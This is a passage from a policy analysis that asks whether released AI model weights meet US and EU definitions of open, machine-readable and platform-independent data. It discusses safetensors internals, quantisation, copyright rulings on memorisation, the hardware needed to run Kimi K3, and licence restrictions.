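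Ownership is harder to determine when an agency starts with a company's model. NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, built its AIGFS forecasting system by training Google DeepMind's GraphCast further on NOAA's own data. The 2016 definition of custom-developed code includes "segregable portions" to which the government could obtain unlimited rights. In an ordinary program, a lawyer can often identify the files the government paid for. Further training usually adjusts the existing weights, so each one is partly the company's work and partly the agency's. Unless the agency stores its changes separately, the model may have no segregable government portion.

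### Why weights are not a format

A specification lets people make new files without relying on an earlier one. A health department official can read Shafranovich's two pages on CSV and write a valid table of hospitals without seeing the education department's table of schools. Similarly, any developer can save newly trained model weights in the Safetensors format.

Weights do not give people this ability. Someone who downloads DeepSeek's V4 can run it, copy it or train it further. Further training produces new weights, but it starts from DeepSeek's numbers, much as a clerk correcting a copy of the school table starts from the existing rows. To make independent weights, a developer would have to train a model from scratch, but the V4 weights contain no instructions for that, and DeepSeek has not released the training data. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) write in *Position* that "source"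 once meant the complete blueprint, whereas open weights provide "only the finished artifact".

Distillation, in which a developer trains a new model to imitate an existing model's answers, is a partial exception. The new model can have a different design and entirely different weights. But the developer uses the old model to generate training examples, which is closer to using a data set than to following a specification, because nothing in the old weights determines what a valid new set would look like.

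The model's design is the closest thing to a specification in a model folder. If a developer gives a new model the same design as Llama, software that already runs Llama can often run the new model too. In that loose sense, "Llama" can name a standard that other developers use with their own weights. They reuse the arrangement of layers and the settings in the configuration file, but they don't need to copy any of Meta's weights.

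Since weights are not a format, saving them in an open one such as safetensors does not settle whether people may copy them.

One reply is that the comparison with a specification is unfair, because a published data set is also a finished product. Nobody can derive next year's school table from this year's, or recover the forms that the schools filled in. A consumer price index is even further from its source data, since it summarises a huge number of prices in a few numbers, yet governments publish price indexes as data without controversy.

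The reply is right about classification. If being a finished product disqualified weights as data, it would disqualify most government data as well, and the federal definitions of data have never required that the public be able to recreate it. The reply also supports treating weights as the contents of a format, because a data set is something a format holds.

The argument is less convincing as a claim that publishing weights does as much for the public as publishing a table. A parent who finds an error in the school table can phone the school and check. A local newspaper can take the ten rows for its town and ignore the rest. Neither is possible with weights, because no single number corresponds to a fact someone could check, and ten numbers out of billions don't describe a town. People get information out of weights mainly by running the whole model, and its output can be wrong even when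 every number in the file is as the developer published it.

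## Machine readability: what a computer can extract from a weights file

A program can extract every number in a weights file exactly and identify which part of the model each number belongs to. It cannot look up the facts that the model learned, because the file has no entries for them. Weights fit the US definition of machine-readable well if the developer also releases the files needed to interpret them. It is less clear whether they meet the EU definition, which mentions individual statements of fact.

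### Inside a safetensors file

Most developers now distribute weights in safetensors. Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, the documentation for the format's software library, describes a file with three parts. The first eight bytes hold the length of the header as a whole number. The header follows in JSON, which OMB also requires for agencies' data inventories. The weights fill the rest of the file as raw numbers, without gaps.

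The header has an entry for each array, which is a list or grid of numbers. Zenn's *Reading Safetensors Headers*, a tutorial for programmers, prints part of the header for SmolLM-135M, a model with about 135 million weights. The entry for its largest array contains four items:

| Item | Value |
|---|---|
| Name | model.embed_tokens.weight |
| Number type | F32, a floating-point number of 32 bits (four bytes) |
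| Shape | 49,152 rows by 576 columns |
| Position | From byte 0 to byte 113,246,208, counting from the end of the header |

Anyone can check this entry by hand. An array with 49,152 rows and 576 columns has 28,311,552 numbers, and at four bytes each they take up 113,246,208 bytes, which matches the header. The next array starts at byte 113,246,208 and ends 2,304 bytes later, which is four bytes for each of its 576 numbers.

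A program can find a single row in the same way. Each row of the big array takes up 2,304 bytes. SmolLM's header is 30,368 bytes, so with the eight bytes before it, the numbers start at byte 30,376. Row 1,000, counting from zero, therefore starts at byte 2,334,376. The program can calculate this position exactly, whereas a program reading the scanned table of schools had to estimate each digit from a picture.

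The header gives the position of every array, so software can also read part of a file without the rest. Zenn's tutorial downloads only SmolLM's header, about 30 kilobytes from a file of roughly 540 megabytes. Hugging Face's website uses this method to show how many weights a model has. Reading part of a file also saves time when a model is spread over several chips, since each chip can load just the arrays it needs. According to Hugging Face, loading BLOOM onto eight graphics chips took 45 seconds with safetensors and 10 minutes with ordinary PyTorch files.

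Safetensors files have no version number and no "magic bytes", a fixed opening sequence that identifies the type of file, so a program has to trust the file's name or try to read the header and see if it makes sense. mmapped.blog's *Transposing tensor files* (2024) proposes adding both. Descriptions of the format can also contain errors that break software. The post's sample header labels the tensor positions "offsets", but the official label is "data_offsets", so a program that looked for the post's label would fail on real files.

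The library also does not check the numbers themselves, which can include infinity or the special value for "not a number", so a readable file can still contain a useless model.

### Why pickle is worse

A pickle file, PyTorch's older format for weights, contains instructions that Python carries out when it loads the file. One instruction can fetch a function by name and another can call it. The function normally rebuilds an array, but in a malicious file it might delete the user's documents or send passwords to a stranger.

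Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) gives this risk as the reason for the new format. The company thinks the risk was acceptable when machine learning was a small field, but not once people were routinely downloading models from strangers.

Pickle could still pass the US test on a literal reading. The law requires that a computer can easily process the data "without human intervention", and Python can load a pickle file that way. But a careful agency would want someone to check a stranger's file before opening it, or would open it on an isolated computer, and either step makes processing less easy. Recent versions of PyTorch reduce the danger by blocking any function outside an approved list unless the user overrides the setting. An agency that has weights in pickle format, as NASA did with Prithvi, can also convert them to safetensors once so that later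 users don't have the problem.

### Whether any meaning is lost

The second half of the US definition requires that "no semantic meaning is lost". Congress did not explain the phrase, and whether weights meet the requirement depends on how strictly one reads it.

On a lenient reading, a file is machine-readable if a program can extract everything the publisher put into it. The scanned table fails because the clerk entered numbers of pupils and the program gets only pixels. A safetensors file passes because the program gets back the same numbers, with the same names and arrangement.

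On a stricter reading, the program must get enough information to interpret the data and use them accordingly. SmolLM's weights file alone fails this test. Each row of the embedding array represents one piece of text, but the list of those pieces is in the tokenizer. Without that list, a program can't tell whether row 1,000 stands for "river", a comma or part of a surname.

Without the configuration file, the program cannot determine how many attention heads SmolLM has. It also needs instructions for using each array. One is named "model.layers.0.mlp.down_proj.weight", a name that only software written for a Llama-style design can interpret. The safetensors format accepts any name, so if somebody renamed the arrays a1, a2, a3 and so on, the file would still be valid, but standard software could no longer run the model.

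Omitting the chat template is less serious, since the weights still produce text without it. But nobody can reliably recover the markers used in training from the weights alone.

Applied to formats, the strict reading would rule out almost every open format, because no general-purpose format can guarantee that publishers explain their data. OMB gives CSV as an example of an open format, but a valid CSV file can have columns named c1, c2 and c3, and a reader can't tell which holds pupils and which holds postcodes. The strict reading makes more sense as a test of a particular publication. That also fits the wording, because Congress defined "machine-readable" for data in a format, and OMB later applied the word to formats themselves.

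The test should apply to a model's whole folder, because OMB lets agencies group data by shared function, and the weights, tokenizer and configuration file clearly share one. The weights file alone passes only the lenient reading, but the folder passes even the strict one in an ordinary case such as Llama, where standard software can load it and run the model without human interpretation. DeepSeek's V4 does slightly worse, since a programmer has to connect its Python scripts to any software that expects a standard template.

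Congress's definition requires that a computer can process the data "without human intervention" and that no meaning is lost. Someone could object that meaning is lost anyway, because even the full folder doesn't reveal what any single weight means. The usual reply, that the law requires only processing, overlooks the second requirement.

A better reply is that a format can lose only a meaning that somebody knew. The education department knew which column was the number of pupils, so a file without headings loses that information. DeepSeek's engineers have no private list of what each weight stands for, so saving the weights in safetensors removes nothing they knew. This does not excuse a missing tokenizer, because the developer has the list of what each token number stands for and has left it out.

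### Quantised weights

Quantisation stores weights in fewer bits and loses some precision. LMSYS's *Toward a Cleaner Quantization Stack in SGLang* (2026) reports that a Qwen model with about 30 billion weights shrank from 61 gigabytes to 22 when stored in a mix of 4-bit and 8-bit numbers. Its accuracy on 1,319 school maths problems fell from 91.1% to 89.4%.

This loss of precision doesn't count against the file format because it happens before anyone saves the file, as if the education department had rounded its pupil numbers to the nearest ten before saving them. It is harder to say whether a program that opens a quantised file has the information it needs to turn the stored values back into weights.

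Suppose one byte in the file has the value 156. In binary that is 1001 1100, and the developer has packed two 4-bit numbers into it, 9 and 12. A common decoding rule is:

weight = scale × (stored number − zero point)

With a scale of 0.02 and a zero point of 8, the two weights in the byte are 0.02 and 0.08. A program that reads the two halves in the opposite order swaps the weights. A program that doesn't unpack the byte reads it as a single number, 156. The header can correctly describe the byte as an 8-bit whole number and still leave out everything a program needs to decode it.

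GPTQ and AWQ, two widely used quantisation methods, work roughly like this but pack their numbers differently. Ferrum, software for running models, reads the settings for both from a separate file, quantize_config.json. If someone copies the weights without that file, the weights file may still contain the scales, but the program will not have the description of how to apply them.

The number type in the header can be misleading. GitCode's *The Comfy guide to Quantization*, which covers the image-generation program ComfyUI, describes files that store 8-bit floating-point numbers but label them as 8-bit whole numbers. A program that relies on the label would read a byte of value 56 as the number 56, when it actually represents 1.0 in a floating-point format with four exponent bits and three fraction bits. ComfyUI's files include an entry that describes the quantisation scheme, so software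 that supports this convention can decode them correctly.

Hugging Face intends to put more of these rules into the format. In April 2026, when safetensors moved to the PyTorch Foundation, the company promised to formalise support for 8-bit floating-point numbers, for GPTQ and AWQ, and for whole numbers smaller than a byte. Progress since then looks partial. GitHub's *Bump safetensors from 0.7.0 to 0.8.0* (2026) quotes release notes in June that list two new 8-bit floating-point types, both for AMD chips. Recording the type in the header prevents errors, because the byte that means 1.0 in the common type means 0.5 in its AMD counterpart.

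The same list of new features has no rule for GPTQ or AWQ. *package nx*, which reimplements the format for OCaml, recognises 4-bit and 6-bit floating-point numbers but not 4-bit whole numbers, so developers must still pack those into a larger type. In July, LMSYS was still listing GPTQ, AWQ and three other quantised formats that software for running models has to handle. It plans a machine-readable list of which formats work with which models and chips, which would be unnecessary if the files contained the information needed to interpret them.

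Aleada, a small tool that maps which parts of a model are quantised, originally recognised quantised arrays by their names. Its developer then tested files from nine quantisation toolchains and found that several of them name these arrays "weight", just as unquantised models do. The tool now examines number types instead, which is a reasonable workaround given that a program cannot simply look up whether an array is quantised.

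Weights can be stored in a way that avoids these problems. According to Debian's *GGUF*, the specification for a rival format, a GGUF file contains all the information software needs to load a model. A quantised GGUF model can therefore meet the strict US test in one file, whereas a quantised safetensors model meets it only if the decoding settings are included and the user's software recognises them. The federal definition has no category for a file that some programs can decode and others misread. An agency releasing such a model would be safer if it also published the full-precision weights.

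### Whether software can look up a fact

The EU's test is whether software can easily extract specific data, "including individual statements of fact", and their internal structure. For the arrays themselves, safetensors meets this test as well as any format could, because a program can identify an array by name, recognise its shape and extract one number from the middle.

A program can extract a fact from a weights file only by running the model on a question. In a CSV file of countries, a program can find the capital of Denmark by going to the row for Denmark and reading the column for capitals. A language model may well be able to answer "Copenhagen", but no position in its weights file contains the word.

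A supporter could argue that running the model counts as extracting the fact, because it takes a few seconds, needs no human help and works for millions of facts. Many other formats also need computation before anyone can read them. A compressed file, for example, is unreadable until a program unpacks it.

A compressed file always unpacks to exactly its original contents, but a model asked for a country's capital gives an answer even if the country does not exist. The answer can also change with the phrasing of the question, and the user needs another source to check it. A program can't list every capital the model can give, because the weights file has no separate entries for them. Researchers can find parts of a model that matter for a particular fact, but they usually do this by running the model and altering its internal values, because the file's layout doesn't show where those parts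 are.

Whether weights are machine-readable depends on what "including" requires in the directive's definition. If every machine-readable format must let software extract statements of fact, weights do not qualify, but neither does a satellite image, whose pixels record brightness rather than facts about the world in any ordinary sense. More plausibly, the directive requires this only for facts that the publisher recorded as such, in which case weights qualify as a collection of numbers. Even then, a public body in the EU could not honestly publish a language model in place of a table and describe the facts in the table as machine-readable.

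### Copies of works inside weights

Memorised text is the best evidence that specific content can be extracted from weights. Courts have considered memorisation in copyright cases, and two rulings from November 2025 appear to conflict.

In Munich, the German collecting society GEMA sued OpenAI over song lyrics. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) reports that the court treated memorisation inside the model as an act of reproduction, separate from the lyrics that ChatGPT showed to users. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* explains that training normally extracts information from its data, but sometimes the parameters take in the data completely, which the court called memorisation. People can test for this by giving a model simple prompts, without web search, and checking whether it repeatedly returns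 the same or nearly the same text.

The court found that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had memorised the lyrics. In the translation by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the lyrics were "reproducibly fixed in the models", and the court did not need to decide how memorisation works in detail. The copyright finding therefore did not require anyone to identify which weights store a verse.

The High Court in London rejected Getty Images' argument that Stable Diffusion, an image model from Stability AI, was an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs. According to Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims*, the court reasoned that a model could count as an "article" in UK copyright law because an article can be intangible. But it held that an infringing copy has to contain a reproduction of the work, and Stable Diffusion did not store any.

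The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. Barry Sookman's *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty* (2025) shows that, by the end of the London trial, the dispute was about a model that "never contains or stores those copies". The judge had to decide whether such a model could infringe merely because its training had involved copies. The Munich court considered lyrics that a model reproduced on request. A British court could accept the London ruling and still find that a model that reproduces a whole song contains it.

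Neither ruling is final. Getty received permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", an issue that a judge thought could have "far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and other software (Tobitt, 2025). Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reported that Getty was about to argue its case in the Court of Appeal, the year after it lost in the High Court. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the German case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

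Courts in other cases have mostly avoided the question of whether weights are copies. In the US case Kadrey v. Meta, according to Taylor Wessing's comparison, the court did not analyse it and considered memorised text only as a possible harm to the market for books. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the EU's highest court thinks Google could be liable for Gemini's responses when they infringe copyright in news articles. A court could agree without deciding what Gemini's weights contain, because the opinion concerns what the model produces.

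The appeal in London matters more for open-weight models than for closed ones. Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that people import Stable Diffusion's weights into the UK only when they download the model. Users of the web version send requests to servers abroad, and the weights stay there. If the Court of Appeal sides with Getty, a developer could presumably avoid this kind of liability by keeping its weights on foreign servers, so the ruling would penalise the more open way of distributing a model.

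The Munich findings slightly strengthen the case that weights are machine-readable, because they show that software can sometimes extract a specific text from a model with simple prompts. But the person writing the prompt has to know which song to ask for and needs the original lyrics to check the result. Neither is necessary when software reads a folder of text files. The findings also cover only the lyrics in the case, so they provide little evidence of how much of the other training data anyone could recover.

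### The 2009 wish for searchable formats

Orszag asked for formats that web search tools can index. This is a useful test of whether the public can find what is in a file, though he did not include it in his definition of an open format.

Google explained the reason for such a rule in comments on access to government information. Only 38% of people looking for government information online went directly to an agency's website, so search engines had to be able to crawl those sites for the rest to find what they needed.

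Weights are easy to retrieve and download, even in part. A search engine could also index the header, since it is ordinary text near the start of the file. But the words in it are names like "model.layers.0.input_layernorm.weight", which Llama-style models share. Someone looking for a flood model is unlikely to search for such a name, and a search for it would return many unrelated models.

The requirement still matters even though a language model could answer many questions better than a search engine, because those answers help only people who already have the model. A county engineer who doesn't know that a federal flood model exists will find it only if the agency has written "flood" in the model card or the catalogue entry.

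## Platform independence: what it takes to run released weights

Almost any computer can open a file of released weights, but far fewer can run the model. Running it takes a program that implements the model's design and, for the largest models, hardware that few organizations own. The 2025 guidance requires only the file format to be platform independent, so released weights usually qualify. They would qualify less often if the test were whether people can use the model.

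A format is platform independent if it isn't tied to one make of computer, operating system or program. This is easy to judge for a table of schools, because anyone who can open the file can also use it. Someone who can open a model's file may still lack a program that can run the model, or enough memory to run it.

Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is a demanding test of platform independence because it has 2.8 trillion parameters (weights) and a design that most software did not yet support.

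### Opening the file

Moonshot published K3 as 96 safetensors files. Programs on Windows, macOS and Linux can read them, even on a laptop far too small to run the model. The chipmaker AMD (2026) used the files' headers, which describe 497,220 arrays, to calculate how K3 would fit on its chips.

Reading safetensors files doesn't depend on one company. Two Hugging Face employees still lead the project's daily work, but the Linux Foundation now holds its trademark and code repository.

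The main obstacle is the download. K3 is 1.56 terabytes, which takes about 35 hours to download at 100 megabits per second. Any data set of that size would take as long, so the format is not the cause. At the file level, K3 is platform independent.

### Finding a program that can run the model

Hugging Face's Transformers library covers a wide range of model designs and suits research. vLLM and SGLang run models on servers for many users at once. llama.cpp runs them on ordinary computers, with or without a graphics chip, and reads GGUF files instead of safetensors. Developers have to add support for a new design to each program separately.

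Running K3 in vLLM required a lot of new code. Most language models keep a growing record of every token in a conversation, but 69 of K3's 93 layers use a fixed-size summary instead. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) reports that the software had to be changed to manage both kinds of memory side by side. K3 also builds its prompts with a Python program instead of a standard chat template, and the vLLM team rewrote that program in two languages.

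vLLM could run K3 on the day Moonshot released the weights, but only because the two teams had worked on it beforehand. Even then, users had to download a ready-made package containing vLLM and everything it depended on, because the dependencies were too complicated to install separately. The launch command also turned on the "trust_remote_code" option for running the developer's Python files.

llama.cpp was not ready. AtomicChat's *Kimi K3 GGUF*, a converted copy of the model, came with a warning that the standard version of llama.cpp would reject the files with an "unknown-architecture" error. Nothing was wrong with the files, and GGUF has a public specification. The program could read the name of the design but had no code for it, so users had to build a modified version of llama.cpp.

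Such gaps usually close for popular models, because volunteers and companies write the missing code. vLLM supported K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the day it was released. An obscure model from a small agency may never get that help, which is a good reason for the G7 countries to ask for deployment code in their own definition.

### Converting weights to GGUF or ONNX

If a program can't read safetensors, someone can convert the weights to another format without changing any of the numbers. *Kimi K3*, a guide from Unsloth, a company that makes tools for running models, describes a GGUF version that keeps the original number types and the original size of 1.56 terabytes. AtomicChat instead converted the weights to an 8-bit type, which nearly doubled the size to 2.96 terabytes without adding any information.

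Most people who convert K3 want it to be smaller, and then they lose precision. Unsloth measured how often its compressed versions gave the same most likely next token as the full model:

| Version | Size | Same most likely token |
|---|---|---|
| Original number types | 1,560 GB | Lossless |
| About 2 bits for most weights | 861 GB | 90.4% |
| About 1 bit for most weights | 594 GB | 78.9% |

Two GGUF files with "Kimi K3" in their names can behave very differently, because the method of compression matters as well as the size. Unsloth also reports perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. The full model scored 1.46, Unsloth's smallest version 2.58, and a slightly larger version from another group 54.56. Unsloth was testing a competitor's version, but a gap that wide is hard to explain by favouritism.

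To run a model from a GGUF or safetensors file, a program must already include code for that model's design. An ONNX file lists the model's operations along with its weights, so any program that implements ONNX's standard operations can run the model, even without code written specifically for it. ONNX is therefore the closest thing to a self-contained, platform-independent model file.

With ONNX, the difficulty lies in converting the model. Somebody has to rebuild its design from ONNX's standard operations, which is easy for a common design but can give slow or awkward results for a new one. ONNX would suit an agency's small flood-forecasting model much better than it would suit K3.

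### How much memory Kimi K3 needs

K3's size comes from simple arithmetic:

1.56 trillion bytes × 8 bits ÷ 2.8 trillion parameters ≈ 4.5 bits per parameter

Moonshot stores most of the weights in MXFP4, a 4-bit number type. Each block of 32 weights also shares an 8-bit scale, which brings the average to 4.25 bits per weight.

These 4-bit weights belong to the model's experts, which are blocks of weights that K3 uses selectively. According to the model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, all but one of the 93 layers have 896 experts, and the model picks 16 of them for each token. Each expert has three arrays of 3,584 by 3,072 numbers. The experts therefore contain:

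92 × 896 × 3 × 3,584 × 3,072 ≈ 2.72 trillion weights

The weights stored at 4.25 bits each take up 1,446 gigabytes, the same figure AMD got from the headers. The other 57 billion weights are 16-bit numbers and add 114 gigabytes. They make up 2% of the weights but 7% of the file, so the average is closer to 4.5 bits per weight than to 4.25.

K3 uses only about 104 billion weights for any one token, but this doesn't reduce the memory it needs, because the next token may require different experts. The computer has to keep all the weights in memory, and their 1.56 terabytes would fill the memory of nearly a hundred laptops with 16 gigabytes each.

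AI chips have much more memory. AMD's MI355X has 288 gibibytes (about 309 gigabytes), and AMD calculated that K3's weights would take up 191 gibibytes on each of eight such chips. A conversation of a million tokens would add about 14 more. That leaves over a quarter of the memory free, though the software uses some of that.

The model also fits on several other hardware setups. A user on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page described running it on 16 of NVIDIA's older H200 chips, and vLLM's *Kimi-K3* gives instructions for Huawei's Ascend chips.

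| Equipment | What it runs | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| 8 NVIDIA B300 or 8 AMD MI355X chips | The original weights | vLLM |
| 16 NVIDIA B200 chips | The original weights | vLLM |
| 16 NVIDIA H200 chips in two machines | The original weights | A user on Moonshot AI's page |
| Four Huawei Atlas 800 A3 machines | A copy converted for Huawei's chips, 1.49 terabytes | vLLM |
| 610 gigabytes of memory, for example a Mac Studio linked to a second computer | The 594-gigabyte copy | Unsloth |

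Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends 64 or more chips with fast connections between them for efficient use. However, AtomicChat ran a compressed copy of the model, about 1.2 terabytes in size, on ordinary processors without AI chips. K3 therefore doesn't strictly need special hardware, but it does need a great deal of memory, and it runs slowly if that memory is slow.

### Number types and routines that favour some chips

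Moonshot says it chose MXFP4 for "broad hardware compatibility". Recent chips from both NVIDIA and AMD can calculate in MXFP4 directly. The H200 can't, so the software has to expand the weights into a larger type while the model runs. The user with 16 H200s got 16.8 tokens per second for a single request and blamed this extra step. The vLLM team got 118 on 16 of NVIDIA's newer GB300 chips. The comparison is rough because the software differed and the newer chips are faster anyway, but it suggests that an unsupported number type slows a model down without making it unusable.

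Chips also need routines, which are short programs for operations such as multiplying two arrays. The fastest routines usually target one manufacturer's hardware. For K3, the vLLM team wrote some routines in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming system, and provided slower, portable versions for other configurations.

The portable versions don't cover every problem. vLLM's *Kimi K3* (2026), a set of recommended settings, marked the H200 as "verified" but turned on a routine that works only on NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips. The user who tried it on H200s got an error. vLLM also loaded 130 gigabytes of weights onto each chip, instead of the roughly 98 an even split would require, which left too little memory for conversations. SGLang loaded the same files correctly, so the fault was in the software.

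Conversion can make a model less portable than the original. The Huawei version is a separate copy for one maker's chips, and another copy on Hugging Face has its expert weights in NVFP4, NVIDIA's own 4-bit data type. An agency that published only such a copy would favour one maker, even if the files were in safetensors. Moonshot's original runs on chips from at least two makers without conversion.

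### Whether the same weights give the same answers

Two chips running the same weights often produce different text, even when the software always picks the most likely token, whereas any program that adds up the pupils in the table of schools will get the same total.

Chips divide long sums into parts and add them in different orders, so rounding makes their results differ slightly. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts with 1.00, each small number is lost in rounding and the total is 1.00. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01.

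The difference is usually too small to matter, but sometimes two tokens are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) shows a case where a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run, "have" was slightly more likely, at 46.65% to 46.64%. All the text after that word could then be different.

Yuan and colleagues ran four models in 12 setups, which combined two types of NVIDIA chip, two or four chips, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests. With ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, one small reasoning model's results on a 2024 mathematics contest had a standard deviation across the setups of 9 percentage points in accuracy and about 9,000 tokens in answer length. A few changed answers can produce that much variation in accuracy, because the contest has only 30 questions, each worth more than 3 points. On a set of 500 problems, the same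 model's accuracy varied by 1 point. With 32-bit arithmetic, the variation disappeared on the contest and nearly disappeared on the larger set.

*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared the text that three models produced on four sets of problems, using identical software on three types of NVIDIA chip. Depending on the model and the problems, between 31% and 100% of answers differed between at least two of the chips. On a single chip, up to 25% of answers changed when the chip processed different requests together.

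Such high figures are possible because one changed token is enough to make an answer count as different. If each token has a probability *p* of changing, an answer of *L* tokens has this chance of containing at least one change:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*L*

If an average of one token in a thousand changes, a 2,000-token answer has an 86% chance of differing somewhere, though it may still reach the same conclusion.

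Cooper and colleagues then wrote routines that add numbers in a fixed order on every chip. Differences disappeared in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and problem set, and only one problem differed in the twelfth. All the chips were NVIDIA's, and they regard agreement between different makers' chips as an open problem. They also found that tests of Llama 3.2 that ran past midnight gave different answers because the model's chat template inserts the current date, not because of the chips.

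The format is still platform independent, since every chip reads the same numbers from the file, but an agency may not be able to promise that it can reproduce an output from the weights alone. If a benefits office uses a model to help decide claims and an applicant appeals a year later, the office would also need a record of the chip, the software version and the settings to reproduce the output, much as Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to keep.

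### The same model from different hosts

Few people will buy eight B300 GPUs to try K3. As *Ventor-QTest* (2026) points out, the cost of the hardware pushes developers towards outside hosts, who run the model and charge for access. The customer sees only the model's name, and the host may actually be running an older version, a compressed copy or even a different, cheaper model.

*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that hosts of the same model charged fairly similar prices but differed in speed, error messages and the length of text they accepted. The study used data from late 2025 on 29 hosts, 23 of which offered DeepSeek-V3/R1. Customers of DeepSeek-V3.2 could get about 90% more speed on average by choosing among hosts than by using DeepSeek's own service. The researchers work on AI Ping, a service that directs requests to different hosts,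 so they have an interest in showing that the choice matters. They did not test whether the hosts' answers were equally good.

*DiFR* (2025) sent 2,000 prompts to five public services for Llama 3.1 8B and compared about 500,000 tokens of output from each with its own copy of the model. Groq stayed close to the reference, while Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. *DiFR* cautions that divergence shows a different setup, not necessarily a worse one. *Ventor-QTest* supports that caution, because two of its measures had little detectable connection with accuracy on a set of hard science questions.

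*You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) found that hosts differed in quality. A host that was good enough for one task could be inadequate for another, and the results changed over time. A customer who cares about accuracy therefore has to test a host on the actual task and retest it later. Someone who downloads a CSV file from a mirror site only has to check that the copy is identical to the original.

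### Whether a model that few can run is platform independent

The 2025 wording favours a narrow reading because it sets a test for the format, regardless of file size. Suppose a weather agency publishes 1,000 terabytes of climate simulations, more than 600 times the size of K3, in a documented format that free software can read. Few people have enough disks to store the data, and analysing all of it takes a large computer, but nobody would call the format closed for that reason.

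This comparison has a weakness. A farmer can open one valley's rainfall data from the climate archive on a phone, but nobody can extract just the part of K3 that answers questions about rainfall, because even a short question may use experts throughout the model. Software can leave some weights on disk and load them when needed, but Unsloth warns that this is much slower.

On the broad reading, a format that only a few people can use is not independent. This fits the purpose of the 2009 directive, since people can't do much with weights they can't run, but it confuses dependence with cost. K3 is very expensive to run, yet a buyer who wants to avoid NVIDIA can use AMD's chips. A tiny model whose only deployment code is in CUDA is platform-dependent even if it runs on a cheap gaming computer, because that computer must have an NVIDIA chip.

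The narrow reading is therefore better as law, though an agency could comply with it literally and still publish weights that no available program can run. Minnesota's 2007 bill suggests a sensible compromise, with its tests for use across platforms and support from more than one vendor. If those tests were applied to a model's design, the tiny CUDA model would fail, while K3 would pass because vLLM, SGLang and AMD's own program, ATOM, can all run it.

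### Whether open weights prevent lock-in

In July 2026, more than 200 organizations, including Amazon, Google, Meta, NVIDIA and OpenAI, signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The statement argues that customers don't want to be "locked into a single provider" and that open weights let them run a model wherever they need to. Many of the signatories sell chips or cloud computing and would benefit if more customers ran their own models.

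Customers of a model with released weights don't have to depend on its developer. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, reported that seven hosts were already offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter on the day the weights came out, most at Moonshot's own price. A customer who fell out with Moonshot could switch to another host and keep using the same model, although K3's licence requires large hosting businesses to reach a separate agreement with the company. Customers of a closed model can't do this if its developer raises the price or withdraws the model.

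Changing models is harder, whether or not the weights are open. Li and colleagues found that customers kept using older models such as Qwen2.5-72B after newer versions came out. They suggest that companies stay with a version because they have already tested it and adapted their prompts to it. Moonshot warns that K3's output may become "highly unstable" if a user switches to it from another model mid-session, or if the software fails to send back K3's earlier reasoning. It recommends software with verified compatibility, such as its own Kimi Code.

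Open weights also do not protect a customer from depending on one chipmaker unless the software supports another maker's chips. For K3 it does, because engineers at vLLM and AMD added that support. A customer using a less popular model might have to pay for that work or keep buying the same chips.

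## Restrictions on reuse in model licences

On a strict reading of the Act, even the MIT licence is not open, but Data.gov's advice to agencies supports a looser reading under which both MIT and Apache 2.0 are open. Under either reading, a licence is not open if it limits who may sell access to a model, what people may do with it or where they may use it. Moonshot AI, Amazon, Meta and Tencent have released weights under licences with such limits.

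### Notices and credit

The MIT licence lets anyone use, copy, change, publish and sell a work, on the sole condition that the copyright notice and the permission itself "shall be included in all copies or substantial portions". Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025) repeats this standard wording. The condition doesn't affect someone who only downloads and runs DeepSeek's V4, but anyone who uploads an altered copy has to keep a short text file with the notice and permission in the folder.

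Apache 2.0 requires people who distribute a changed version to mark the files they changed, keep the existing notices and supply the licence. It also gives users permission to use the contributors' patents, but they lose it if they sue claiming that the work infringes a patent. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models under Apache 2.0 in August 2025. Microsoft had exclusive rights to OpenAI's API on its Azure platform, but GeekWire pointed out that the licence allowed any cloud provider to offer gpt-oss.

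The 2009 wording rules out only restrictions that would "impede" reuse. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences meet it, because they require people to keep a licence text file, which doesn't impede anything they want to do with a model. On a strict reading of the Act, both licences fail, and so does the Creative Commons attribution licence (CC-BY).

OMB accepts CC-BY even though it requires attribution. MIT's conditions are lighter, since someone who only uses the work doesn't have to credit anyone, so an agency that accepts CC-BY has no good reason to reject MIT. Apache 2.0 is a slightly harder case because it imposes extra duties, but none of them excludes any user or purpose.

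*Open Licenses*, a page in Data.gov's resource library that advises agencies, lists CC-BY as an example of an open licence. It defines the term as permission to access, reuse and redistribute a work "with few or no restrictions". The page conflicts with OMB's memorandum, which has more authority, but an agency may use CC-BY either way.

The page is more useful for what it rules out:

- The licence may not charge for selling or giving away the work.
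- Everyone who receives a copy must get the same rights without signing another licence.
- The licence may not discriminate against any person, group or field of activity, such as business or research.

### Names that users have to display

Giving credit is more of a burden when the developer chooses the wording and where it appears. Moonshot's July 2025 licence for Kimi K2 added one condition to the MIT licence, and Willison called the combination "janky". Any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, had to display "Kimi K2" prominently in its user interface.

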